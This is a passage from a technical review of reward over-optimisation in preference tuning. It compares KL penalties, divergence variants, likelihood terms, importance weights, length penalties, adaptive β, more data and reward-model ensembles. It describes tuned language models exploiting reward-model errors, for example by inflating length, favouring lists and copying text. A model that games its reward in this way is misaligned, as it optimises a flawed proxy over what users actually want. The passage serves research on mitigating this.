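| Olmo 3, number of DPO pairs | Competition mathematics | Later, still rising when the other two began to fall |
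| Tülu 2, three passes of PPO | Precise instruction-following | About 500 updates, halfway through the first pass |
| Tülu 2, three passes of PPO | Judged chat quality | End of the third pass |

Stopping even earlier may be better for factual recall. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, models that assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred answers did better on two sets of factual questions, and in DPO that likelihood tends to fall as training continues.

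If each ability has a single peak, stopping before the earliest peak or after the latest one is a mistake, because another stopping point would be better for every ability. Between those peaks, more training improves some abilities at the expense of others, so the best stopping point depends on what the model is for. Choosing by average benchmark score also favours some abilities over others, because those with more tests count for more. A suite with four mathematics tests and one chat test favours a later stop than a suite with one mathematics test and four chat tests.

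The benchmarks used to choose a checkpoint become preference proxies themselves. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score is like best-of-n sampling, but among models instead of answers. Choosing from a few dozen checkpoints allows much less optimisation than thousands of training updates, but a biased benchmark can still lead to a bad choice, as AlpacaEval would have in the Tülu 2 run.

Some benchmarks reward longer answers, so when Ettinger and colleagues chose the final Instruct models after reinforcement learning, they gave more weight to benchmarks that do not if average scores were tied. Their vibe tests could also catch faults that the benchmarks missed, but the results depend on the readers' tastes. Developers can check for selection effects more directly by leaving some benchmarks out of the selection process. If the selected checkpoint beats its neighbours only on the benchmarks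 used to select it, its lead probably reflects noise or bias.

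## Does regularisation reduce the decline?

Regularisation often stops preference tuning from making a model worse, but it seldom produces a better model than stopping training at the right time. A regulariser is an addition to the training objective that discourages certain changes to the model. Some regularisers only slow the usual rise and fall in performance, or hold the model at one point on that curve. Others may raise the peak. To tell these apart, experiments have to compare each method's best result, because comparing final models after a long run favours whichever method changed the model least.

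The evidence for a higher peak is strongest for importance weighting and for a rule that keeps the model near answers the reward model was trained on. Both results come from experiments that used a gold reward model in place of people.

### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a language model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but models at the same KL divergence from the starting model had the same gold score at every penalty strength, including zero.

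The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

A short calculation shows why a penalty acts like a stopping rule. Suppose the proxy score rises by $c$ for each unit of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is roughly true. Training then maximises

$$c\,d - \beta d^2, \qquad \text{which peaks at} \quad d = \frac{c}{2\beta}$$

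The model settles at that distance however long the run lasts, and halving β doubles the distance. On the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, setting β to half its best value gives 61% of the best gain, and setting it to twice its best value gives 85%. The developer has to choose β instead of when to stop, which can take more compute because each value of β needs its own run.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model from its own recent version, so even their runs without a KL penalty had some regularisation. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

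### Divergences that charge more for unfamiliar answers

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it charges too little for answers that the preference data hardly cover. They measure coverage with

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\rho(y)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

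The KL divergence averages the logarithm of ρ, while $C$ averages ρ. Suppose a tuned model always gives the same answer. If the reference model gives that answer once in 100 draws, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and $C$ is 100. If the reference model gives it once in a million draws, the KL divergence only triples, to 13.8 nats, but $C$ rises to a million.

This matters because $C$ limits the damage that errors in the reward can do. By a standard inequality, the average error on the tuned model's answers is at most

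$$\sqrt{C \times \text{mean squared error on the reference model's answers}}$$

With a typical error of 0.1 on the reference model's answers, the limit rises from 1 when $C$ is 100 to 100 when $C$ is a million. The chi-squared divergence equals $C - 1$ up to a constant factor, so penalising it keeps this limit low.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, builds the penalty into DPO by replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho + \log\rho$ in the loss for both answers. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a given model depends on how well the data cover that model's answers, and that the trained model is never much worse than the reference model. These results do not guarantee a higher peak than DPO reaches in practice.

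*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, which replaces $\log\rho$ with $(\log\rho)/\rho$. This divides β by ρ, so an answer that has lost half its probability gets twice the β. The table shows how much an answer's probability must change to create a gap of 1 in implicit reward when β is 0.01 and the other answer's probability stays the same.

| Method | Replacement for $\log\rho$ | Rise in the preferred answer alone | Fall in the rejected answer alone |
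|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log\rho$ | 100 nats | 100 nats |
| χPO | $\rho + \log\rho$ | 4.6 nats | 99 nats |
| SquaredPO | $(\log\rho)/\rho$ | Cannot reach it | 3.4 nats |

χPO mainly restrains increases in probability, and SquaredPO mainly restrains decreases. SquaredPO should therefore do more to prevent likelihood displacement. A theoretical result in the same paper gives the same ranking. Under mild assumptions, DPO's loss is compatible with solutions in which every compared answer keeps at most 37% of its original probability. The corresponding limit is 57% for χPO and 100% for SquaredPO, so SquaredPO's loss no longer forces a fall.

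In the next experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.99% fell again in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. Under DPO, 99.63% fell in all four epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The gap was narrower for a much smaller Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, where 93.72% fell again in the second epoch under DPO and 25.56% under SquaredPO.

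Preventing these falls did not make the summaries better than DPO's best. The next table shows how often GPT-4, as judge, chose each tuned model's summary over the untuned model's.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Stopping DPO after one epoch would have produced as good a model as SquaredPO did. SquaredPO was far ahead after four epochs, but its best win rate was no higher than DPO's after one. The stated uncertainties are about one point, so none of the three methods clearly improved on the untuned model. Their benchmark scores after one epoch were also nearly equal. Length-corrected AlpacaEval scores ranged from 29.2 to 29.6, and scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, were between 7.90 and 7.93.

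SquaredPO might do better with its own settings, since the researchers used values that are standard for DPO. But the shared β of 0.01 also makes DPO look more fragile than it needs to be. With SquaredPO at that β, the gap reaches 1 after the rejected answer has fallen only about 3.4 nats (see the table of gaps). DPO would need a β of about 0.3 to reach the same gap after the same fall. The experiment does not show whether SquaredPO beats DPO when DPO uses a higher β.

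### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping the preferred answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The extra term is the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning, and λ sets its weight. It distinguishes between models with the same DPO loss. In the earlier example with three possible answers, models X and Y both had a DPO loss of 0.62, although X gave the preferred answer a probability of 0.75 and Y only 0.10. With λ at 0.1, the total loss becomes 0.65 for X and 0.85 for Y.

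Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive this loss in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* from a contest between the model and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the model's answers as little reward as possible. Giving a low reward to answers that don't appear in the comparisons doesn't worsen the fit, so the model gains nothing by moving probability to such answers. Solving the contest yields the DPO loss plus the likelihood term. Liu and colleagues add that changing β only rescales each pair's gradient, while the likelihood term changes its direction.

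The gradient condition from Yuan and colleagues shows what the change in direction does. Write $s$ for DPO's current push on a pair. The parameters now move along $(s+\lambda)\,g_w - s\,g_l$. In the earlier example where both answers lost probability, the squared gradient lengths were 4 for the preferred answer and 9 for the rejected one, and the overlap was 5. The two log-probabilities now change in proportion to

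$$\text{preferred: } 4\lambda - s, \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } 5\lambda - 4s$$

The preferred answer's log-probability rises once λ exceeds a quarter of $s$, and the rejected answer's rises too once λ exceeds 0.8 of $s$. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports a case where both rose after researchers added the term. Because $s$ shrinks as the answers separate while λ stays fixed, the model increasingly learns to imitate the preferred answers late in training. Whether that helps should depend on how good those answers are.

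DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug*, is a more selective version that applies a penalty only when the preferred answer has become less likely than under the reference model. This suits tasks with few correct answers, but it could block useful changes, since win rates in the Pythia experiments improved while the preferred answers were losing probability.

The likelihood term has its best results on reasoning tasks. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat over several rounds on competing solutions the model had generated. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. They describe the term as crucial, but the gain also includes the effect of repeated rounds and new solutions. The bilevel method also tied the model to correct solutions and raised GSM8K accuracy.

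Experiments with this combination have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that it scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for two kinds of Zephyr model. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it still over-optimised when β was 0.01. The theoretical guarantees for this loss also assume that blending the answer distributions of two permitted models always gives another permitted model. Neural networks of a fixed size do not satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantees can fail without it.

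### Importance weights

Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of DPO's decline to where its training pairs come from. Near the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like a reward term plus a squared term, and the squared term acts as a KL penalty if the pairs come from the current model. In ordinary DPO, they come from an earlier model. As the tuned model moves away from that model, the squared term stops matching the KL penalty and can push probability towards answers outside the data.

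Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that reflects how likely the current model is to write both answers:

$$w = \min\big(\rho_\theta(y_w)\,\rho_\theta(y_l),\; \epsilon\big)$$

The cap ε keeps a few pairs with very large weights from dominating an update. Weights can also shrink quickly, as they do for the sky-blue pair from the first section. In the second row of the table there, the preferred answer had gained 2 nats and the rejected one had lost 6, so the weight is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. By the third row, the answers had lost 2 and 20 nats, so the weight is less than a billionth and training on that pair has in effect ended.

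This amounts to early stopping applied to each pair, a comparison Nguyen and colleagues make themselves. In their summarisation runs with a loose β, the weighted version settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats without using an evaluation set to decide when to stop. Most of the other methods they tried declined.

The method also seems to raise the peak. It had the highest average win rates at every β the researchers tested. With β at 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still did better, so it does more than slow training. The main qualification is that the same gold model labelled the pairs and judged the summaries.

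The researchers also compared five methods on chat, with one epoch of training and β at 0.05. The first two columns give win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, as scored by a reward model in the first column and as judged by GPT-4 in the second.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
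| DPO with a likelihood term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Importance weighting beat DPO by about three points on dialogue according to both judges. Its lead on AlpacaEval is too small to distinguish from noise, since a win rate near 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. χPO was the only other method that avoided over-optimisation on summaries at the loosest β, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's dialogue answers to χPO's. Methods that held up better in long or loosely constrained runs therefore did not always give better answers after a normal run.

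### Keeping to answers the reward model has seen

A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, but the region where the reward model is accurate may have a different shape. Dai and colleagues try to map that region directly. They train the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in the answers it learned from. Let $\mu(a\mid s)$ be the probability it predicts for token $a$ after text $s$. An answer counts as unsupported if $\mu$ is zero for any of its tokens.

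The evidence that this test finds the reward model's weak spots comes from answers generated during reinforcement learning. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the answers were supported, about as often as on its own test set. Agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance, when the answers were unsupported. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

The method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, changes how PPO values each token. A *value* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the model adds token $a$ to text $s$. The usual estimate applies only to supported tokens:

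$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \mu(a\mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text with the token added, $a'$ is the next token, and γ discounts later rewards. An unsupported token gets the lowest possible value, so the model learns to avoid it. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values once the model has stopped using unsupported ones. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages good answers that the reference model is unlikely to produce.

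Dai and colleagues tested this method on Alpaca-7B with proxy reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With all three proxies, the gold reward rose with the proxy reward throughout and ended higher than with any rival method, including plain PPO, a KL penalty and reward-model ensembles. Runs with several KL coefficients over-optimised at distances where the new method was still improving. This is the clearest case of a regulariser changing the curve, because none of the KL coefficients tested reached the same gold reward.

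Another method compared in the experiment, constrained PPO, first finds the proxy score at which quality seems to peak and then holds the score near that value during training. The proxy score stayed near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Two models with the same proxy score can therefore differ in quality, so capping the score is not a reliable substitute for measuring quality.

The method deals only with unfamiliar answers. If labellers favoured long answers within the data, the reward model will score them higher too, and the method may miss this bias if every token is supported. Unfamiliar prompts are also a problem because the reward model may have seen no good answer to them. Dai and colleagues also note that a gold model is more consistent than people, so the size of the benefit with human preferences remains uncertain.

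### Length penalties

A length penalty targets one known fault in the proxy. It subtracts α for every token from the reward before DPO's derivation begins. Working through the same algebra gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the preferred answer is longer, the last term already explains part of the label, and the model has less left to learn from the pair. With α at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer cuts the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.38. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

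*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested the length penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Win rates still rose and then fell. A model that can no longer raise its score through length can still exploit other features of the proxy. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, and gave higher win rates after correcting for length. But it did worse than ordinary DPO while the model was still close to the reference model, and the researchers suspect it might even make over-optimisation worse.

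In Nguyen and colleagues' dialogue comparison, the reward model rated length-penalised DPO two points above ordinary DPO, but GPT-4 rated it 13 points below. GPT-4's bias towards longer answers could account for some of that difference, so the result does not establish that the answers were worse. Mathematics scores avoid this bias. In the 2024 comparison by Meng and colleagues, the length-penalised method, R-DPO, lowered GSM8K accuracy in all four settings, perhaps because shorter answers leave less room for working.

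### LSC-DPO and a new check on GSM8K

A method from October 2026 adjusts β during training instead of adding a penalty. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, use it to counter the shrinking of DPO's weight on well-separated pairs. After each batch they update

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta m - z^*)\big]$$

where $m$ is the batch's average gap in log-probability ratios, η is the speed of adjustment and $z^*$ is the target for the gap in implicit reward. If $\beta m$ exceeds the target, β falls. The rule settles at $\beta = z^*/m$, which keeps DPO's weight near 0.40 when $z^*$ is 0.4.

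This regulariser is unusual because it loosens β as the model moves away from the reference model. At a gap of 50 nats, it pushes the answers apart slightly less than DPO with β fixed at 0.01. At 400 nats, it pushes more than twice as hard, because DPO's push has almost vanished. In a long run, the model could therefore drift further than it would under DPO. Qu and colleagues trained for only one epoch and report scores at the end, so their results cannot show whether the method delays a decline.

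Within that epoch, LSC-DPO scored higher than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval, with 22.7 against 19.2 for Llama 3 8B and 22.1 against 17.2 for Qwen3 8B. Qu and colleagues used other data to narrow the target to between 0.35 and 0.45, but they reported the best AlpacaEval scores within that range. The Qwen3 gain depends on the choice of target, since moving it from 0.35 to 0.40 reduces the score to 18.9. Standard errors are typically at least one point.

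In the same experiments, raising DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.8 reduced Llama 3's AlpacaEval score from 19.2 to 6.6, about the same as before preference tuning. A constraint this tight prevents decline from over-optimisation, but it also prevents gains, because the model barely changes.

On GSM8K, LSC-DPO scored about the same as DPO, and both scored higher than the starting model. The table lists these scores next to those from Meng and colleagues, whose training recipe Qu and colleagues followed.

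| Method | Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qu and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.3 | 49.2 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 38.7 | 55.0 | 84.5 |
| LSC-DPO | not tested | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| R-DPO (length penalty) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 84.2 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 54.4 | 84.2 |
| SimPO | 31.5 | 52.5 | 84.8 |
| CPO | 46.9 | 48.2 | 83.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 48.8 | 46.5 | 80.0 |
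| ORPO | 50.0 | 44.4 | 67.5 |

The first two columns should be close, but DPO loses about 8 points in one and gains about 6 in the other. Qu and colleagues also ran the 2024 study's released models through their own tests and report results very similar to those of their own models. The reversal therefore probably comes from how the two groups ran or scored GSM8K, and much of the 2024 loss in this setting may have been a change in answer format. This check does not cover the 19-point loss that Meng and colleagues found in Llama 3 Instruct.

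The new scores also weaken the case for likelihood terms. Three methods that include one, CPO, SLiC-HF and ORPO, seemed to protect the Llama models' mathematics in 2024. Here all three did worse than DPO on both models, and ORPO lowered Qwen3's score by almost 15 points. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback are general chat answers from many models, and they may contain worse mathematics than Qwen3 already writes. Pang and colleagues' pairs, by contrast, were about reasoning problems. The length penalty led to the lowest GSM8K score of all on Llama 3, lowering it by almost 10 points, but did no harm on Qwen3.

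Comparisons of regularisers on chat also depend on the judge. Qu and colleagues used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, to test eight preference-tuned models released with the 2024 study. All eight scored below the starting model's 26.4%, in contrast to the models' results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. CPO came closest at 22.4%, while DPO scored 16.3%, its length-penalised version 14.5% and SLiC-HF 7.7%.

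## Do better reward models and more preference data postpone the decline?

Better reward models and more comparisons postpone the decline and raise the peak, but each further improvement requires much more data than the last. New comparisons of the tuned model's own answers help more than the same number of old ones. Combining several reward models also helps, except where they make the same mistakes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from gold reward models, so it reveals little about instruction-following or mathematics.

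### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on 90,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose smoothly with the size of the reward model. In their formula for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, they could use the same $a$ for every size, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count.

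A lower $b$ postpones the peak much more than it raises it, as these invented values with $a = 1$ illustrate.

| b | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

Lowering $b$ by a fifth nearly triples the KL divergence at the peak but raises the best gold score by only about a third. A developer who replaces a reward model with a larger one but keeps the old stopping point would therefore miss part of the benefit. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $b$ to failures on unfamiliar answers, so they interpret a lower $b$ as greater robustness.

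### More comparisons

More data also raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Larger reward models generally improved faster above this threshold, but they needed nearly as much data as small ones to reach it. The researchers warn that this similarity may be peculiar to their set-up, because it contradicts some of their other internal results.

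With 2,000 comparisons, the reward model was limited by the amount of data rather than the number of training updates. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through the 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. The three extra passes left the gold score unchanged, but the 6,000 extra comparisons raised it substantially.

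### How the best gain grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in which the best achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written to real users' prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score each reward model reached for any number of answers per prompt.

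For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The returns to data therefore diminish steeply. The exact form is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$ when the labels were free of noise.

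The pattern also held with noisy labels. The researchers drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The square-root form then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, although $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model. None of the fits includes a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, even though the smallest dataset was well below that size.

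The number of prompts and the number of training updates also changed with $M$ between these runs. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Training made a single pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the number of updates rose from one to 500. The curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training.

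### The bound and its proof

The formula comes from a simplified model of preference tuning. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool suitable, so $p$ measures how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. A method sees the labels of $M$ comparisons and may move at most $K$ nats from a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the starting model satisfies

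$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ from the section on measurement. The part with $M$ comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most 2$M$ answers, of which no more than 2$pM$ on average suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the highest reward above the mean among the suitable compared answers, or zero if none is above the mean. For any positive $t$,

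$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le \log(1+2pM) + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2$$

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's, and the right-hand one comes from replacing the largest exponential with the sum of them all. Dividing by $t$ gives the same inequality as for the KL bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of the KL divergence. Choosing the best $t$ completes the proof.

A simple strategy achieves about 70% of the bound when $p$ is 1 and both $M$ and $K$ are large. It compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which takes about $M$ comparisons and gives their complete ranking, then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer. With noisy labels, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough comparisons.

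### Why the KL budget should grow with the data

If $K$ is smaller than $\log(1+2pM)$, the comparisons could support more optimisation than the budget allows. If $K$ is larger, the extra optimisation cannot raise the bound, and with a real reward model it risks exploiting the model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows with $\log M$. The table shows the limit set by the data when $p$ is 1, the matching KL divergence, and the number of best-of-n draws needed to reach that divergence.

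| Comparisons | Highest possible gain (standard deviations) | Matching KL budget (nats) | Best-of-n draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3,300 |
| 6,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 33,000 |
| 60,000 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 330,000 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 1.6 million |

Collecting 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, and justifies 6.2 more nats of optimisation. Doubling the largest dataset would add only another 0.13 standard deviations.

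These figures illustrate the formula but do not describe the experiment. The 8,192 draws in the tests correspond to a KL divergence of only 8.0 nats, so if $p$ were 1, the KL limit would have stopped the peaks from rising after about 1,500 comparisons. The peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, which fits the theory only if $p$ is far smaller. The theory also treats each answer's reward as unrelated to the others, whereas a trained reward model is useful only because it generalises to answers outside its data. The bound can explain why returns diminish, but real reward models can exceed it.

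The bound also does not predict over-optimisation. Once $K$ passes the data limit, the bound stays flat, while the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fall. The bound stays flat because the best proxy in the theory scores each answer at its expected reward given the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared gets the average score, so optimisation does not favour it. A real reward model can score such an answer far too high.

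Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model in these tests either. They used best-of-n and also reweighted the same pool of 8,192 answers, giving more weight to answers with higher proxy scores. Reinforcement learning can produce answers that would almost never appear in such a pool, so its best KL budget may grow differently as the amount of data increases.

### Comparisons of the tuned model's own answers

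Developers can collect comparisons in rounds instead of making one large dataset. After each round of tuning, the current model writes new answers, labellers compare them, and developers train a new reward model. This addresses the likely cause of the decline, because the new reward model learns from kinds of answers that were missing from the old one's training data.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if the same total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and the distances add up:

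$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Splitting the run into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. In the earlier example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at the original peak from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula must fail for large $k$, since it implies that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with PPO in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold scores dropped below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, when tuning restarted from the reference model, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences. Most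 of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The experiment separates the effect of new data from the effect of more data. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But training it on only the latest round, which kept the dataset at its original size, also improved gold scores substantially, so new answers help even without more data. Keeping the old comparisons may have helped more than usual here, because 1,000 comparisons is very little data for a reward model.

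The starting model for each round of tuning mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the reference model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest tuned model, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which gives later rounds a narrower range of answers to train on. Starting from a blend of earlier models worked better than continuing from the latest one, but it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised badly.

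Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last, describes short rounds. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round, well into the decline, so their result does not necessarily contradict the formula. Training in rounds still requires early stopping, because a better reward model in the next round cannot be relied on to repair a model that has already collapsed.

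### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this invented example, one reward model badly overrates answer Q.

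| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The mean selects Q, while the two cautious rules select P. During PPO, a language model trained on the mean can learn to produce outputs on which the reward models disagree in this way. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5 times when training used the mean, but only about 20% when it used the variance penalty.

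In best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules prevented any decline up to 12,500 draws, whereas taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single reward model with clean labels and up to 75% above it with noisy ones. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it for the whole run without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered its gold score considerably.

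Coste and colleagues found that ensembles add to the benefit of larger reward models and more data, and that four or five members were enough. Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, but the models can share much of their network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

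These results may overstate the benefit of ensembles because the label errors were random and so favoured no particular kind of answer. But human labellers may consistently prefer longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can then learn the same preference.

### Why shared errors limit ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human comparisons of summaries and chat answers. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On summaries, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

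Reward models that were equally accurate on familiar answers disagreed on the answers that optimisation selects. This counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, for which they found weak evidence.

The disagreement also made ensembles of separately pretrained reward models more useful. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of many summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick above the reference model's summary in 85.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining and 90.0% with five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores fell least often with separately pretrained ensembles. But the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and PaLM 2, which was not trained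 on them, detected more over-optimisation.

Ensembles failed where every member made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such faults, and training amplified all of them far beyond their levels in the data. About 8% of both preferred and rejected chat answers in the data were lists, but after tuning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

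The limit is easy to calculate for noise. Suppose each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\tau^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\tau^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reward models reduces the variance by 40%, and even infinitely many could reduce it only by half, because the shared part remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the tuned model approaches the one that is best for the average reward, including any bias the reward models share.

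Cautious rules don't remove this problem, because they only help when the reward models disagree. If all five models give lists higher scores, the variance is low and the lowest score is still high. Ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but to underestimate it far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Tuning moves a language model's answers towards that region.

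### Training on discovered mistakes

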